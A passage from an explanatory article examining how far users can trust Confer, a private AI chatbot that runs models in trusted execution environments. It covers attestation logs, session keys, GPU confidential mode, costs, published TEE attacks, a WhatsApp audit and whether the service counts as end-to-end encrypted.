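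The two methods catch the last two kinds of cheating in the table only afterwards. Ana's laptop would accept the changed image as soon as it appeared in the log, and she would learn of the problem only if someone rebuilt the release or read the code. Until then, the operator could read her messages. The log creates a risk of getting caught, which strongly deters a company that sells privacy and has Marlinspike's reputation to protect, but deters it less if a government forces it to act.

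The app must also check who added a release to the log. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that if the app trusted every entry, an attacker could add one. Sigstore, a widely used project for signing software and logging the signatures, tells its users to check which log they are consulting, which service confirmed the signer's identity, and who the signer is. Confer's users leave these checks to the app, so they have to trust Confer to decide which releases are genuine and rely on outsiders to notice a bad one.

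### Session keys and stored chats

Marlinspike's post says that each Noise session has its own temporary keys, which give the connection forward secrecy. Someone who records the encrypted traffic today and steals a long-term key next year still can't decrypt the recording. This relies on a calculation called a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

Ana's laptop and the TEE both use the public numbers 5 and 23. The laptop picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 10. The TEE picks 7, does the same and sends 17. The laptop then raises 17 to the power of 3, the TEE raises 10 to the power of 7, and both take the remainder after dividing by 23:

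17³ mod 23 = 14 and 10⁷ mod 23 = 14

Both now have the number 14, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17, and with numbers this small could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real exchanges use numbers too large for any known computer to do this. When the session ends, both sides delete their secret numbers and the key, so nobody can steal them later. The prototype by Biderman and colleagues uses temporary keys in the same way.

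Goodin explains Confer's forward secrecy differently, writing that the 32 bytes of passkey material let the private key change regularly. That can't be right for stored chats, because those 32 bytes have to stay the same. The keys that change are the ones used for the connection between the user's device and the TEE.

A thief who gets the keys of one session can read only what passed through that session, but forward secrecy does not protect Ana's stored ciphertext from a thief who also has her root secret.

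Even one session can contain messages from earlier ones, though. Marlinspike's post describes language models as stateless, meaning that they retain nothing between requests. To continue Monday's conversation on Friday, Ana's laptop has to send Monday's messages again, so someone who broke into Friday's session could read those too. Starting a new chat for each new subject limits this exposure, although Confer's memory feature makes this less effective.

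### What Confer has published

Goodin wrote that Confer runs "entirely on open source software", and heise online's report *Confer* notes that the source code is on GitHub. The developer in the Privacy Guides thread describes two published projects, the image and the proxy. The image contains the instructions for building the server's disk. The proxy is a Java program that receives messages over Noise and passes them to a model. The developer didn't find the code that handles accounts and billing.

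That covers the parts that matter most for reading messages, but "entirely" is an overstatement because the image includes NVIDIA's drivers, and NVIDIA publishes only part of their source code.

By the usual definition, Confer's own code is open source only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The front page of openinertia's copy of the image repository shows no licence. If Confer's original has none either, people can read the code, but ordinary copyright applies and other companies can't safely build on it. Anyone could still look for a backdoor, but it would be harder for a rival to run the same software and for its engineers to find flaws in the process.

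Rebuilding a release looks fairly easy from the README, which lists Nix as the only prerequisite and gives two commands to run. These produce the kernel, the initial disk, the main disk, and a command line containing the root hash. A volunteer could use them to calculate the measurements and compare them with the log. Comparing hashes doesn't require running the image, which the Privacy Guides developer warned takes machines beyond a hobbyist's reach.

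The design does allow people with the know-how to check the code, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation tells its readers, but nobody outside Confer appears to have published the result of such a rebuild. The thin documentation, a complaint in the Privacy Guides thread *Confer*, probably makes a rebuild harder.

Open-source developers have struggled with the same problem for years. In 2025, participants in one of Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* discussed how to organise independent rebuilders. They asked whether a rebuilder would cost too much to set up, and what users should do when some rebuilders fail and others lie. For Confer, even a single rebuild by a well-known security researcher would be valuable. But Confer keeps releasing new versions, and a rebuild of January's version would not verify the one that decrypts Ana's message in December.

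### Can the proxy send messages to other companies?

The Privacy Guides developer read the proxy's code as forwarding requests to OpenAI, to Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, or to any other address that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Another participant, who isn't a developer, also noticed references to Together.ai, something called OpenAIClient, and Tavily, a web search service. If the live proxy decrypted Ana's message inside the TEE and then sent it to OpenAI, the TEE would protect the message only until it reached OpenAI, which could read it.

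The name OpenAIClient is weak evidence that the proxy sends messages to OpenAI. Many programs unconnected to OpenAI, including vLLM, use its request format, so a proxy could use an OpenAI client to talk to a model running in the same VM. The image fits that explanation because it contains both vLLM and the proxy's Java software, and Marlinspike writes in his post that Confer runs the model inside a confidential VM.

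The references to Together AI are harder to dismiss. They could be left over from an early version or from testing, or Together AI could be serving some of the models. Neither participant quotes the code or describes the settings on Confer's own servers, so their posts support the claim that the proxy can forward messages but not that Confer uses it to forward users' chats.

The answer depends on the settings, which attestation can verify only if it covers them. If the destination is in the measured image, anyone can find it in the published files, and Confer can't change it without a new release. If the operator supplies it after the VM starts, the measurements could be the same for either destination. COCOON records a hash of its settings in a fourth register so that a client can check them too. Confer could settle the question by publishing its production settings and showing how the measurements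 cover them.

### Bugs, unmeasured files and the web page

Even if every measurement matches, the software may have bugs. A measurement identifies only the program that started. If an intruder later exploits a flaw to take over that program, the hardware will go on signing the same measurements. According to the security firm zkSecurity, NEAR AI reported that attackers had exploited a flaw in SGLang, a program that does the same job as vLLM, and that the breach exposed user data and possibly live requests to its confidential AI service. Confer deliberately keeps its image minimal, which leaves fewer places for flaws, but the image still contains a full model server, GPU drivers and a Java program. Researchers have also attacked the TEE hardware itself, and successful attacks of that kind can undermine the quote.

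Some files may not be measured. One reader of the image repository noticed that the model's weights, its learned values, seemed to load from a separate disk without dm-verity. If that's correct, the operator could replace the model without changing the measurements. The new model couldn't send Ana's messages anywhere by itself, so they would probably stay private, but she couldn't tell that a different model was answering her.

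The most awkward gap is on Ana's side. When she opens Confer in a browser, the browser downloads the page's code from Confer, and that code performs the handshake, checks the quote and looks up the release. A dishonest operator could therefore compromise her privacy without touching the TEE, and the evidence about the server would still be accurate. It could send Ana a page that skips the checks, or one that performs them properly and also sends a copy of her message somewhere else. The manifest in the log covers only the server image, so a page altered for her alone would leave no entry there.

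An installed app reduces this risk. Apple distributes Confer's iPhone app through its store, which makes it harder for Confer to send one person a special version. Users still can't easily tell whether the app matches any published source code. Tinfoil (2026), a rival private AI service, offers a separate program that runs on the user's computer. It checks the server against a public log, accepts only the key that the TEE has attested, and passes messages from other apps through the verified connection. Its source code is public under the open-source AGPL-3.0 licence, so outsiders can examine and change it.

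Users of Tinfoil's program have to trust it too, but they can install one version and keep it, whereas a web page can change every time they load it. They also have to find the program, install it and point their apps at it. Marlinspike has spent his career removing steps like these, because most people won't take them. But most people wouldn't need to run a separate checker for Confer. If a few hundred suspicious users ran one and also compared the web page's code, an operator who wanted to cheat one person would have to be sure that person wasn't among them.

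## Choosing where the model runs

Confer needs this checking because it runs the model on a computer that Ana doesn't control. She could avoid the problem by running a model on her own machine. In principle, she could also use a service that computes on encrypted text without decrypting it. Or she could use an ordinary chatbot and trust the company's promise not to keep her chats.

### A model on Ana's own computer

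If the model runs on Ana's laptop, her messages never leave it, so she has no server to check. Nobody else even learns that a conversation took place, which no online service can offer. Portnoy and Klosowski find AI features in messaging apps less concerning when they run entirely on the device, but add that some features need too much computing power to run there.

Memory usually limits which models a computer can run. To answer quickly, the computer has to hold all of a model's parameters, the values it learned in training, in fast memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and would take up about 408 GB at the same precision. According to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), it runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop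 workstations. A pair with enough memory costs thousands of dollars, while a year of Confer costs about $420.

People with cheaper hardware have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 below.

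For many private tasks, a weaker model is good enough. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Private Inference* uses a local model to sort incoming messages by urgency, and sends only research jobs with no personal content to the cloud. Another pointed out that a home workstation still needs attestation if its owner wants to use it from a phone, because someone could break in and alter the machine while the owner was out, and the owner would want to know before typing anything.

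### Computing on encrypted text

Suppose Ana wants a server to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. She adds a secret number, 50, to each and sends 62 and 80. The server returns 142, and Ana subtracts 50 twice to get 42. Homomorphic encryption uses the same idea, but it also allows multiplication and hides the numbers far better.

A language model does billions of additions and multiplications for every word it writes. With homomorphic encryption, each of these is done on ciphertexts much larger than the numbers they encrypt. Small errors also build up in the ciphertext, and the server has to repeatedly run a slow extra step to clear them. In May 2025, Biderman and colleagues wrote that existing privacy techniques either made the answers worse or were several orders of magnitude slower. If "several" means three, a ten-second reply would take nearly three hours.

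With homomorphic encryption, Ana wouldn't have to trust the maker of the processor or the software on the server to keep her text secret. One participant in a Privacy Guides thread about Goodin's article plans to wait for it for that reason, but anyone who wants a capable private chatbot now has to choose something else.

### A promise not to keep logs

An ordinary server adds no delay and can run any model, including closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters. Many companies promise not to keep what users send. Mozilla lists "zero data retention", the business version of this promise, among the things closed-model vendors include by default and open-model users often have to arrange themselves. But the customer can't see whether the vendor keeps this promise, as with an opt-out from training.

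Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss email company Proton, uses encryption but still has this gap. Goodin wrote that Lumo's encryption was more complicated than Confer's but the result for users was largely the same. A participant in the thread about his article called this "kind of bogus", because Lumo had no TEE in January 2026 and Proton's servers handled the text before encrypting it for storage. Goodin's comparison holds for old chats, which Proton can't open once it has encrypted them. But while Lumo generates a reply, its users have to rely on Proton's promise because they can't check the server as Confer's users can.

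### How Confer's server produces a reply

When Ana's message reaches Confer, the proxy inside the VM decrypts it and passes it to vLLM, the program that runs the model. vLLM splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and sends them to the GPU for the model's calculations. The GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, so a TEE that covers only the main processor would leave Ana's message exposed there. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the prompt, the model's weights and the intermediate results pass through the GPU's memory.

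NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU blocks the rest of the machine from accessing its memory, and the CPU and GPU encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU decrypts the tokens, computes on them as usual, and encrypts the result before sending it back.

The README in openinertia's copy of the image repository doesn't name the GPU or mention its confidential mode. But Marlinspike's claim that the host never sees plaintext can be true only if the GPU is in that mode, so Ana's device needs evidence about both chips.

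### Does every user need a separate machine?

Confer's users can share a VM and its copy of the model, which matters because giving each user their own would be far too expensive. Attestation identifies the software, and the image contains nothing specific to any one user, so thousands of devices can check the same running VM. Each device then sets up its own encrypted channel to it.

vLLM can also work on many conversations at once. To produce each token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and after reading a weight it can use it for sixteen conversations almost as easily as for one. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at two bytes each. Sixteen private copies would need more than 1,000 GB, while sixteen users sharing one copy need 64 GB plus some working memory for each conversation. Biderman and colleagues tested confidential GPUs with up to 128 requests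 at a time.

Sharing a TEE creates a risk, because only the software separates Ana's text from that of strangers. The hardware protects everyone's text from Confer's administrators, but it wouldn't stop a bug in vLLM or the proxy from showing one user's reply to another. Ordinary chatbots have the same problem.

### How much confidential mode slows the model

In a TEE, the model does ordinary arithmetic on plaintext, and the extra work is mostly encrypting data as it moves between the chips. Homomorphic encryption would slow the model down. Someone in the thread about Goodin's article expected proper encryption to slow Confer down and was puzzled to find it much faster than Lumo.

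Biderman and colleagues measured the effect of confidential mode by running the same models with and without it on an H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Model size | Test conditions | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4 to 16 requests at once | About 28.5% slower |
| 8 billion | 4 to 16 requests at once | About 4.6% slower |
| 3 billion | Average over batches of 1 to 128, with 256-token prompts and 48-token answers | 22% loss in requests per second |
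| 32 billion | Same as above | 0.3% loss in requests per second |
| 32 billion | Prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Just under 1% longer wait |

Encryption slows small models proportionally more because they do less arithmetic between transfers. If encryption adds 2 milliseconds to each step, an 8-millisecond step takes 25% longer, while a 400-millisecond step takes only 0.5% longer.

The slowdown grew considerably with 32 or more requests at once. The researchers consider batches this large untypical of interactive chat, but a busy service has a financial reason to use them, because each GPU can then serve more people. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance in confidential mode at 98% of normal. NVIDIA has an interest in a high figure because it sells the chips, but for large models the Stanford results show, if anything, a smaller slowdown.

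The prototype's most noticeable delay came at the start of each chat, when attestation took 2 to 6 seconds. Confidential mode would add at most 0.2 seconds to a reply that normally takes 20 seconds, so with attestation the first reply would arrive after 22 to 26 seconds, and later ones after about 20. Part of the initial delay came from contacting Azure's and NVIDIA's attestation services. An app could hide much of the initial delay by checking the server while the user is still typing.

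Running a model in a TEE can also be cheap. Phala's *OpenAI*, a price page from a company that offers models on GPUs in a TEE, gives the cost of GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million tokens of output. Suppose Ana sends 1,000 tokens and the model writes 2,000, including the reasoning it does before answering:

(1,000 × $0.15 + 2,000 × $0.60) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00135

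At that price, Confer's monthly fee of $34.99 would pay for about 26,000 replies. Long chats cost more because the app resends the earlier messages each time. With 50,000 tokens of input, each reply would cost $0.0087, and the fee would cover about 4,000. Few people send that many messages in a month. This suggests that the TEE isn't the main reason for the high price. The example doesn't show Confer's profit, because the company also has to pay its staff, serve its free users and keep GPUs ready for busy hours, and larger models cost more to run.

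### Which models Confer uses

Confer didn't name its models when it opened, and people on Privacy Guides and Hacker News looked for the names but couldn't find them. One Hacker News commenter thought the model wrote like GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but writing style is poor evidence of who made a model.

Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service* reports that Confer uses open-weight models. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that the free model may refuse questions censored in China, which suggests that a Chinese company trained it. That would not be unusual. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Running a Chinese model on Confer's servers doesn't send anyone's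 chats to China, because the weights are only numbers that vLLM uses in its calculations. The model does keep the behavior it learned in training, including which topics it refuses to discuss.

Without the names of Confer's models, nobody can measure how far they trail the best chatbots, but Mozilla's figures show how close an open-weight model could get. On 1 September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by about four months on average.

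The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The gap was larger in a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. The models' developers ran many of the tests that Mozilla cites, so small differences don't mean much.

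Moonshot also concedes that K3 still lags in conversational polish, which may matter more than the coding scores to people who use Confer to talk things through.

Developers have released stronger models of both kinds since September, and a TEE can run even the largest open ones. Tinfoil's *Chat models* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Storing all the parameters at four bits each takes about 1,400 GB, so Tinfoil has to spread the model over many GPUs. Confer could presumably offer such a model too, if it were willing to pay for the hardware.

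A participant in the thread about Goodin's article wondered whether private AI would always lag because it can't learn from its users' chats. Another replied that companies like Confer usually use models trained by other companies rather than training their own. Confer's models can therefore improve without anyone learning from Ana's chats, but Confer depends on those companies continuing to publish their weights.

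Confer's early version also lacked some simpler features. One Hacker News commenter found no way to export chats and copied a conversation out by hand. An export function would have to run on the user's device, because Confer's servers hold only ciphertext. With one, Ana could have saved her chats before she deleted her passkey. A Privacy Guides participant complained that there was no simple way to delete an account.

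### What a web search reveals

Confer's model can search the web and open pages. One early user noticed this in *Confer* but hadn't seen an explanation of how it did so privately. A search company has to read a query to answer it, so a search can send part of a private conversation outside the TEE.

Tinfoil (2026) says that in its own service, a program inside the TEE writes a search query based on the conversation, sends it over an encrypted connection directly to the search company, and gives the results to the model. Tinfoil can't read the query in transit. The search company can read it, but the request comes from Tinfoil's account, not the user's.

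This hides who is asking, though the query itself may identify them. Suppose Ana has told the chatbot where she works, and then asks how much notice she has to give before quitting. The model might search for the notice period in her country, or it might add her employer's name and her job title. If she works for a small company, the second query could identify her.

The reference to Tavily in Confer's code suggests that Confer uses, or has used, that company for its searches. If it does, Tavily may share queries with other search companies when its own index can't find the content, according to its privacy policy. The policy also lets Tavily use personal information to improve its services, although people covered by European privacy law can object. Attestation can help Ana check which software sends the query, but it has no effect on what the search company, or any other outside tool a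 chatbot uses, does with the query afterwards.

### Other private AI services

| Service | Who can see the text during a reply | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confer | Software inside the TEE | The server's measurements, against a public log and source code |
| Proton Lumo | Proton's servers | Very little about the server |
| Venice | The server, or only software inside a TEE where the model runs in one | Attestation, for models in a TEE |
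| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Software inside Apple's protected servers | The server's measurements, against a public log, but only part of the source code |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design | Software inside protected servers | Nothing yet, because it is a design and not a service |

Venice is harder to classify than the others. The documentation of *proxy* (2026), an outside tool for verifying AI servers, lists Venice among the services that can run models in a TEE. The tool runs between a user's program and the service, verifies the server's attestation, and returns an error if a required check fails. A technically skilled customer can therefore verify some of Venice's models, but users of Venice's app may not all get the same protection.

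Apple's system is the closest to Confer's in the table, but its users have to put more trust in a single company. Apple designs the server chips, writes the server software and makes the phone that does the checking. It publishes the server software for researchers to examine, but only some of its source code. With Confer, one company makes the processor, another makes the GPU and Marlinspike's company writes the proxy. Users still have to trust all three, but none controls the whole system.

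Anthropic says the design it published with the security company Pattern Labs is meant to show users that their data stays private and to protect Claude's weights from theft. Confer doesn't need to protect weights, because it runs open-weight models that anyone can already download. Claude's weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company has a commercial reason to build much of the same technology even if users never ask for more privacy.

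Marlinspike told Cowen that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", but Constantin reports that he accepts the big labs could build one. If one did, its users could have both a leading closed model and a server they could check, which would remove one of the main reasons to put up with an open-weight model. Marlinspike is already helping Meta build something of the kind.

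## How far the hardware and software can be trusted

When Ana's laptop accepts the server's quote, it has confirmed that someone with a genuine chip's signing key signed measurements that match one of Confer's releases. Ana still has to trust the chipmakers to have kept those keys safe and designed the TEE well. She also has to trust whoever can open the server's case and whoever wrote the software inside the VM, which means Marlinspike's company for the proxy, NVIDIA for its drivers, and many other developers for vLLM and Ubuntu.

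### Which chips Confer uses

The README in openinertia's copy of the image repository lists NVIDIA's drivers but doesn't name the maker of the main processor. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the confidential mode on NVIDIA's GPUs needs a processor that can run confidential VMs, such as one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Confer therefore almost certainly uses Intel or AMD processors, and possibly both. An attack that works only on TDX, or only on SEV-SNP (the current version of AMD's technology), may not affect Confer.

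### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Some published attacks require physical access to the server, while others require only control of the host, the ordinary software that starts the VM and runs outside it on the same machine. Most of the attacks described below appear in *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a history of the technology by the security engineer Ryan Hurst.

| Attack | Access it required | What it exposed | Products |
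|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical, on servers with DDR4 memory | Contents of encrypted memory | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical, on servers with DDR4 memory | A key that signs quotes | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system, on servers with DDR5 memory | Keys that sign quotes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's confidential mode |
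| StackWarp, 2026 | Control of the host | A way to interfere with programs inside the VM | AMD SEV-SNP |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Control of the host | Prompts to a language model, word for word | Intel TDX |

WireTap attacks SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates single programs. Confer isolates a whole VM, so WireTap doesn't apply to it directly. Battering RAM would be a threat only if Confer ran on older AMD servers, because Intel's TDX servers and AMD's newer ones use DDR5 memory.

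TEE.fail is harder to dismiss. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that it defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. Confer's choice of processor therefore probably matters little. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier's post, and the equipment costs $1,000, according to Hurst.

Someone with a stolen signing key could produce a valid quote for a server that has no protection. Ana's laptop would accept the signature and measurements and send her message. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail and WireTap, told Ars Technica that users can't tell a reputable data centre from an attacker's basement. "I don't even have a way to verify where the server is," he said in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

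An operator can reduce this risk by publishing a list of its chips and having the app refuse a quote from any other. A key stolen from a second-hand server would then be useless against that operator's users, though a key stolen from one of the operator's machines would still work. Meta adopted controls of this kind for WhatsApp. The README describes how Confer's users check the software but doesn't mention checking which machine runs it. If Confer has no such list, adding one would be a fairly easy improvement.

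Intel and AMD responded to the physical attacks by saying they don't design these products to stop someone who can tamper with the machine. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the Flashbots forum, makes the same point. Schneier disagrees because he thinks physical access is exactly what a TEE should protect against. The chipmakers are entitled to set limits on their products, but Schneier's standard is the right one for Confer's promise that the company can't read users' chats, because whoever houses Confer's servers has physical access to them.

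A fix for the hardware may be a long way off. According to a passage a reader copied into the comments on Schneier's post, early TEEs encrypted at most 256 MB of memory, a small enough amount to use a stronger form of encryption. Server chips may have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger form would slow them down badly.

TDXRay is more worrying for Confer if Confer uses Intel processors, because it required no physical access. Researchers from UC San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts from a language model running inside a TDX VM. They used a side channel (information that leaks from the way a program runs) and did not break any encryption. Hurst considers this the result that most directly undermines the idea of private AI. A company that controls the host could carry out such an attack remotely, and the main purpose of a TEE is to hide data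 from that company. Whether the attack would work on Confer depends on the processor and on how the model's software behaves, and nobody has published a test.

If Confer uses AMD processors, TDXRay doesn't apply, but StackWarp might. StackWarp affects every generation of AMD's designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD has released updates for it. AMD also fixed a flaw that let someone load malicious microcode, the lowest level of a processor's own software. Google reported that flaw to AMD in September 2024, and it became public in February 2025. Updates like these protect Ana only if the operator installs them and her app refuses servers without them.

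Hurst also describes how Mark Ermolov extracted a root key from an Intel chip called Gemini Lake in March 2026. No update can repair the damage, since the key is part of the hardware. But Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer chip, and nobody has demonstrated the same attack on current server processors.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's AI system

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages on Meta's servers. It runs in confidential VMs on AMD processors, with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so its hardware is close to whatever Confer uses. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found 28 issues. Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections.

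Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* attributes the problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the basic idea of a TEE. It describes four of the problems in detail.

The server read some configuration files after the TEE had taken its measurements. A malicious Meta employee could have used those files to make the server load extra code, such as code that records every message, and the quote would still have looked correct. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and limits the characters that settings can contain.

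The VM also trusted tables describing the machine's hardware, which the TEE didn't measure either. False tables could have exposed memory that held messages and encryption keys. Meta wrote its own bootloader, the program that starts an operating system, to check the tables. Tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

Another flaw was in how WhatsApp checked for old firmware. AMD regularly fixes the firmware behind its TEEs, and WhatsApp used the version number in a server's attestation report to check that the server had the fixes. But compromised firmware could put a false number in the report. WhatsApp now compares the number with a certificate signed by AMD, and the app refuses any version below a set minimum.

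Finally, nothing in a quote showed when the TEE had made it. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have saved its quote and connection keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta now puts a random value from the user's connection into each quote, so a saved quote fails on any later connection.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially. It left the other eight unfixed, which were low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons in an appendix to the audit report. It also automated its builds and began publishing the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. Trail of Bits thinks Meta could have caught many of the flaws earlier by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

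The auditors expect other companies to make the same mistakes, and it is unclear whether Confer has avoided them. If Confer's production settings and model weights are unmeasured, as readers of its code suspected, they have the same problem as WhatsApp's configuration files. Confer checks the key in the quote, which stops a thief who has copied only the quote. A thief who has also stolen the matching private key could reuse both, unless the quote contains something new from Ana's laptop each time. An auditor would want to check whether it does, and whether the app requires up-to-date firmware.

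Confer is ahead of Meta in one respect, because it designed its image so that outsiders could rebuild it in full. Trail of Bits found that outsiders would have trouble doing this with Meta's images.

It is unclear whether anyone has audited Confer in this depth. The developer in the Privacy Guides thread read the published code, which is useful but doesn't test a running system. Meta has far more security engineers than Confer, and auditors still found eight serious flaws in its system, so Confer's probably has some too. Even an audit report that listed many problems would be better for Confer's users than no report, because Confer could then fix them.

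### Critics and defenders

Daniel Kahn Gillmor's 2025 article for the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, gives the fullest case against relying on TEEs. People use end-to-end encryption so that they don't have to trust the company that carries their messages. But a company that runs a TEE has the physical access that the 2025 attacks required, and it may come under pressure to use it. Gillmor mentions hacking, politics, money, court orders in any country where the company operates, and "billionaire whims". He adds that someone could coerce or trick a chipmaker into giving up its signing keys. He concludes of WhatsApp that "if Meta wants to cheat, or is forced to, it can probably peek".

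He also doubts that anyone will examine the software properly. Meta had promised source code for only some components, and much of what runs in its TEE is a language model, which is very hard to audit. An audit would also be expensive, and he asks who would pay for it. Confer publishes more of its code than Meta had promised to, which partly addresses this concern. But paying for audits is harder for Confer, because it is a small company with less to spend and each new release needs to be audited again.

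In a post on his own site that is also called *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, Gillmor advises anyone who wants AI in their chats to at least run it on their own computer. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski argued that AI and secure messaging still conflict despite TEEs.

Both articles are about messaging apps, so they apply only partly to Confer. When someone asks an AI to summarise a WhatsApp group, messages that no server could previously read go to a server, including messages from people who never agreed to it. Most people who use Confer, by contrast, would otherwise have typed the same words into ChatGPT, where the company can read them without attacking any hardware, so Confer removes a risk for them. Gillmor's argument does apply in full to someone who would otherwise have used a local model or kept the matter to themselves.

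Unlike the other critics, Hurst believes in the technology. He names Confer, Signal and Apple's Private Cloud Compute as real systems whose privacy guarantees would be hard to achieve any other way. But he points out that Intel built SGX for desktop computers, largely to protect films and other copyrighted material from the machine's owner. Cloud companies then used it on servers where strangers' programs share a processor and the provider controls everything around it. Hurst thinks this history explains why researchers keep finding side channels, and he doesn't expect patches to put an end to this.

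That history applies more to SGX than to the confidential VMs that Confer uses, since AMD and Intel designed SEV and TDX for the cloud. Hurst accepts this but points out that the VM and the host still share caches and other parts of the processor. StackWarp and TDXRay support his point. Hurst concludes that a TEE greatly improves protection against curious administrators and ordinary break-ins, but only partly protects against a well-funded attacker with physical access or expertise in side channels.

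Two other experts have judged Confer itself. JP Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the BLAKE family of hash functions, and Mallory Knodel, who works on encryption and internet policy, both considered it imperfect but among the best designs available. Aumasson also complained about missing documentation, most of which Confer could supply in a few pages. Without knowing the processor, the firmware policy or the exact contents of the quote, outsiders can't tell which of the published attacks to worry about.

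Aumasson and Knodel compare Confer with other online chatbots and find that it does well. Gillmor's view doesn't really contradict theirs, because he compares a TEE with never sending the text to a server, and any online service does badly by that standard. Confer seems a sensible choice for Ana's question about leaving her job, because the people most likely to misuse that chat are employees, advertisers and thieves who copy a database, and few of them could carry out TEE.fail. A journalist whose source is hiding from a government has a much more capable opponent and should keep the source's name off any server.

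### Does Confer have end-to-end encryption?

Confer's stored chats are end-to-end encrypted in the ordinary sense, because only Ana's devices can decrypt them. The dispute is about live messages. Matthew Green points out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that the great encryption projects of the past decade were all relatively simple because no server ever had to process the data.

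Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* says that adding AI stretches the definition of end-to-end encryption by changing what counts as an "end" and where that end can be. It concludes that TEEs are not enough for the strict confidentiality that end-to-end encryption requires. *AI Assistants*, an article in an NYU newsletter, says that homomorphic encryption keeps text as confidential as end-to-end encryption does because both rely on cryptography, whereas a TEE relies on a physical device.

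Feisty Duck's *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way but Falls Short* argues that AI on a server breaks end-to-end encryption because it shares a message with someone other than the intended recipient. That is a good objection to an assistant in WhatsApp, but not to Confer, because the model is the intended recipient of a Confer user's messages.

The better objection is that the people in a Signal conversation own the phones at both ends, while a Confer user owns only one end. The other is a machine in a data centre, which the user can't inspect and which the operator or its hosting company can open. Someone who seizes Confer's servers while they are running, and can defeat the TEE, can read what people are typing, whereas someone who seizes Signal's servers gets ciphertext.

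Signal messages can also be exposed on a user's phone, since end-to-end encryption, as Portnoy and Klosowski note, has never guaranteed what happens after a message arrives there. But an attacker who breaks into one phone gets one person's messages, whereas one of Confer's servers may handle messages from thousands of people, who have no say in how the operator looks after it.

Confer's description of itself would therefore be more accurate if it used "end-to-end encryption" only for stored chats and said that live messages are encrypted to a TEE. The wording matters because some people will rely on it when deciding what to type. It also matters to Signal users. If every company with a TEE calls its service end-to-end encrypted, Signal users will no longer be able to use the term to identify services that keep plaintext off servers altogether.

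### Could AI break the encryption itself?

Even with perfect hardware, Confer would depend on mathematical problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be. In October 2026 Tyler Cowen asked Marlinspike whether AI's recent advances in mathematics would break cryptography, and he replied, "I don't know." Conversations with Tyler published the interview on 25 November.

Marlinspike thought the concern was valid, since AI may turn out to be better than people at these problems. He took some comfort in thinking that more people have worked on the problems behind cryptography, and probably for longer, than on the problems AI had recently solved. Someone who knew the field had told him that "a lot of people" had worked on the solved problems, but this turned out to mean dozens. The damage could be as mild as needing longer keys. At worst, all public-key cryptography would fail, and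 people could no longer trust software updates or the connection to their bank.

Public-key cryptography covers methods that let two computers agree on a secret, or check a signature, without having shared a secret first. Confer needs it to set up each session. In the earlier example with the numbers 5 and 23, finding the laptop's secret means solving

5ˣ mod 23 = 10

Nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer with the large numbers used in real exchanges, though a large enough quantum computer could do it. An AI system might discover a method that doesn't need a quantum computer.

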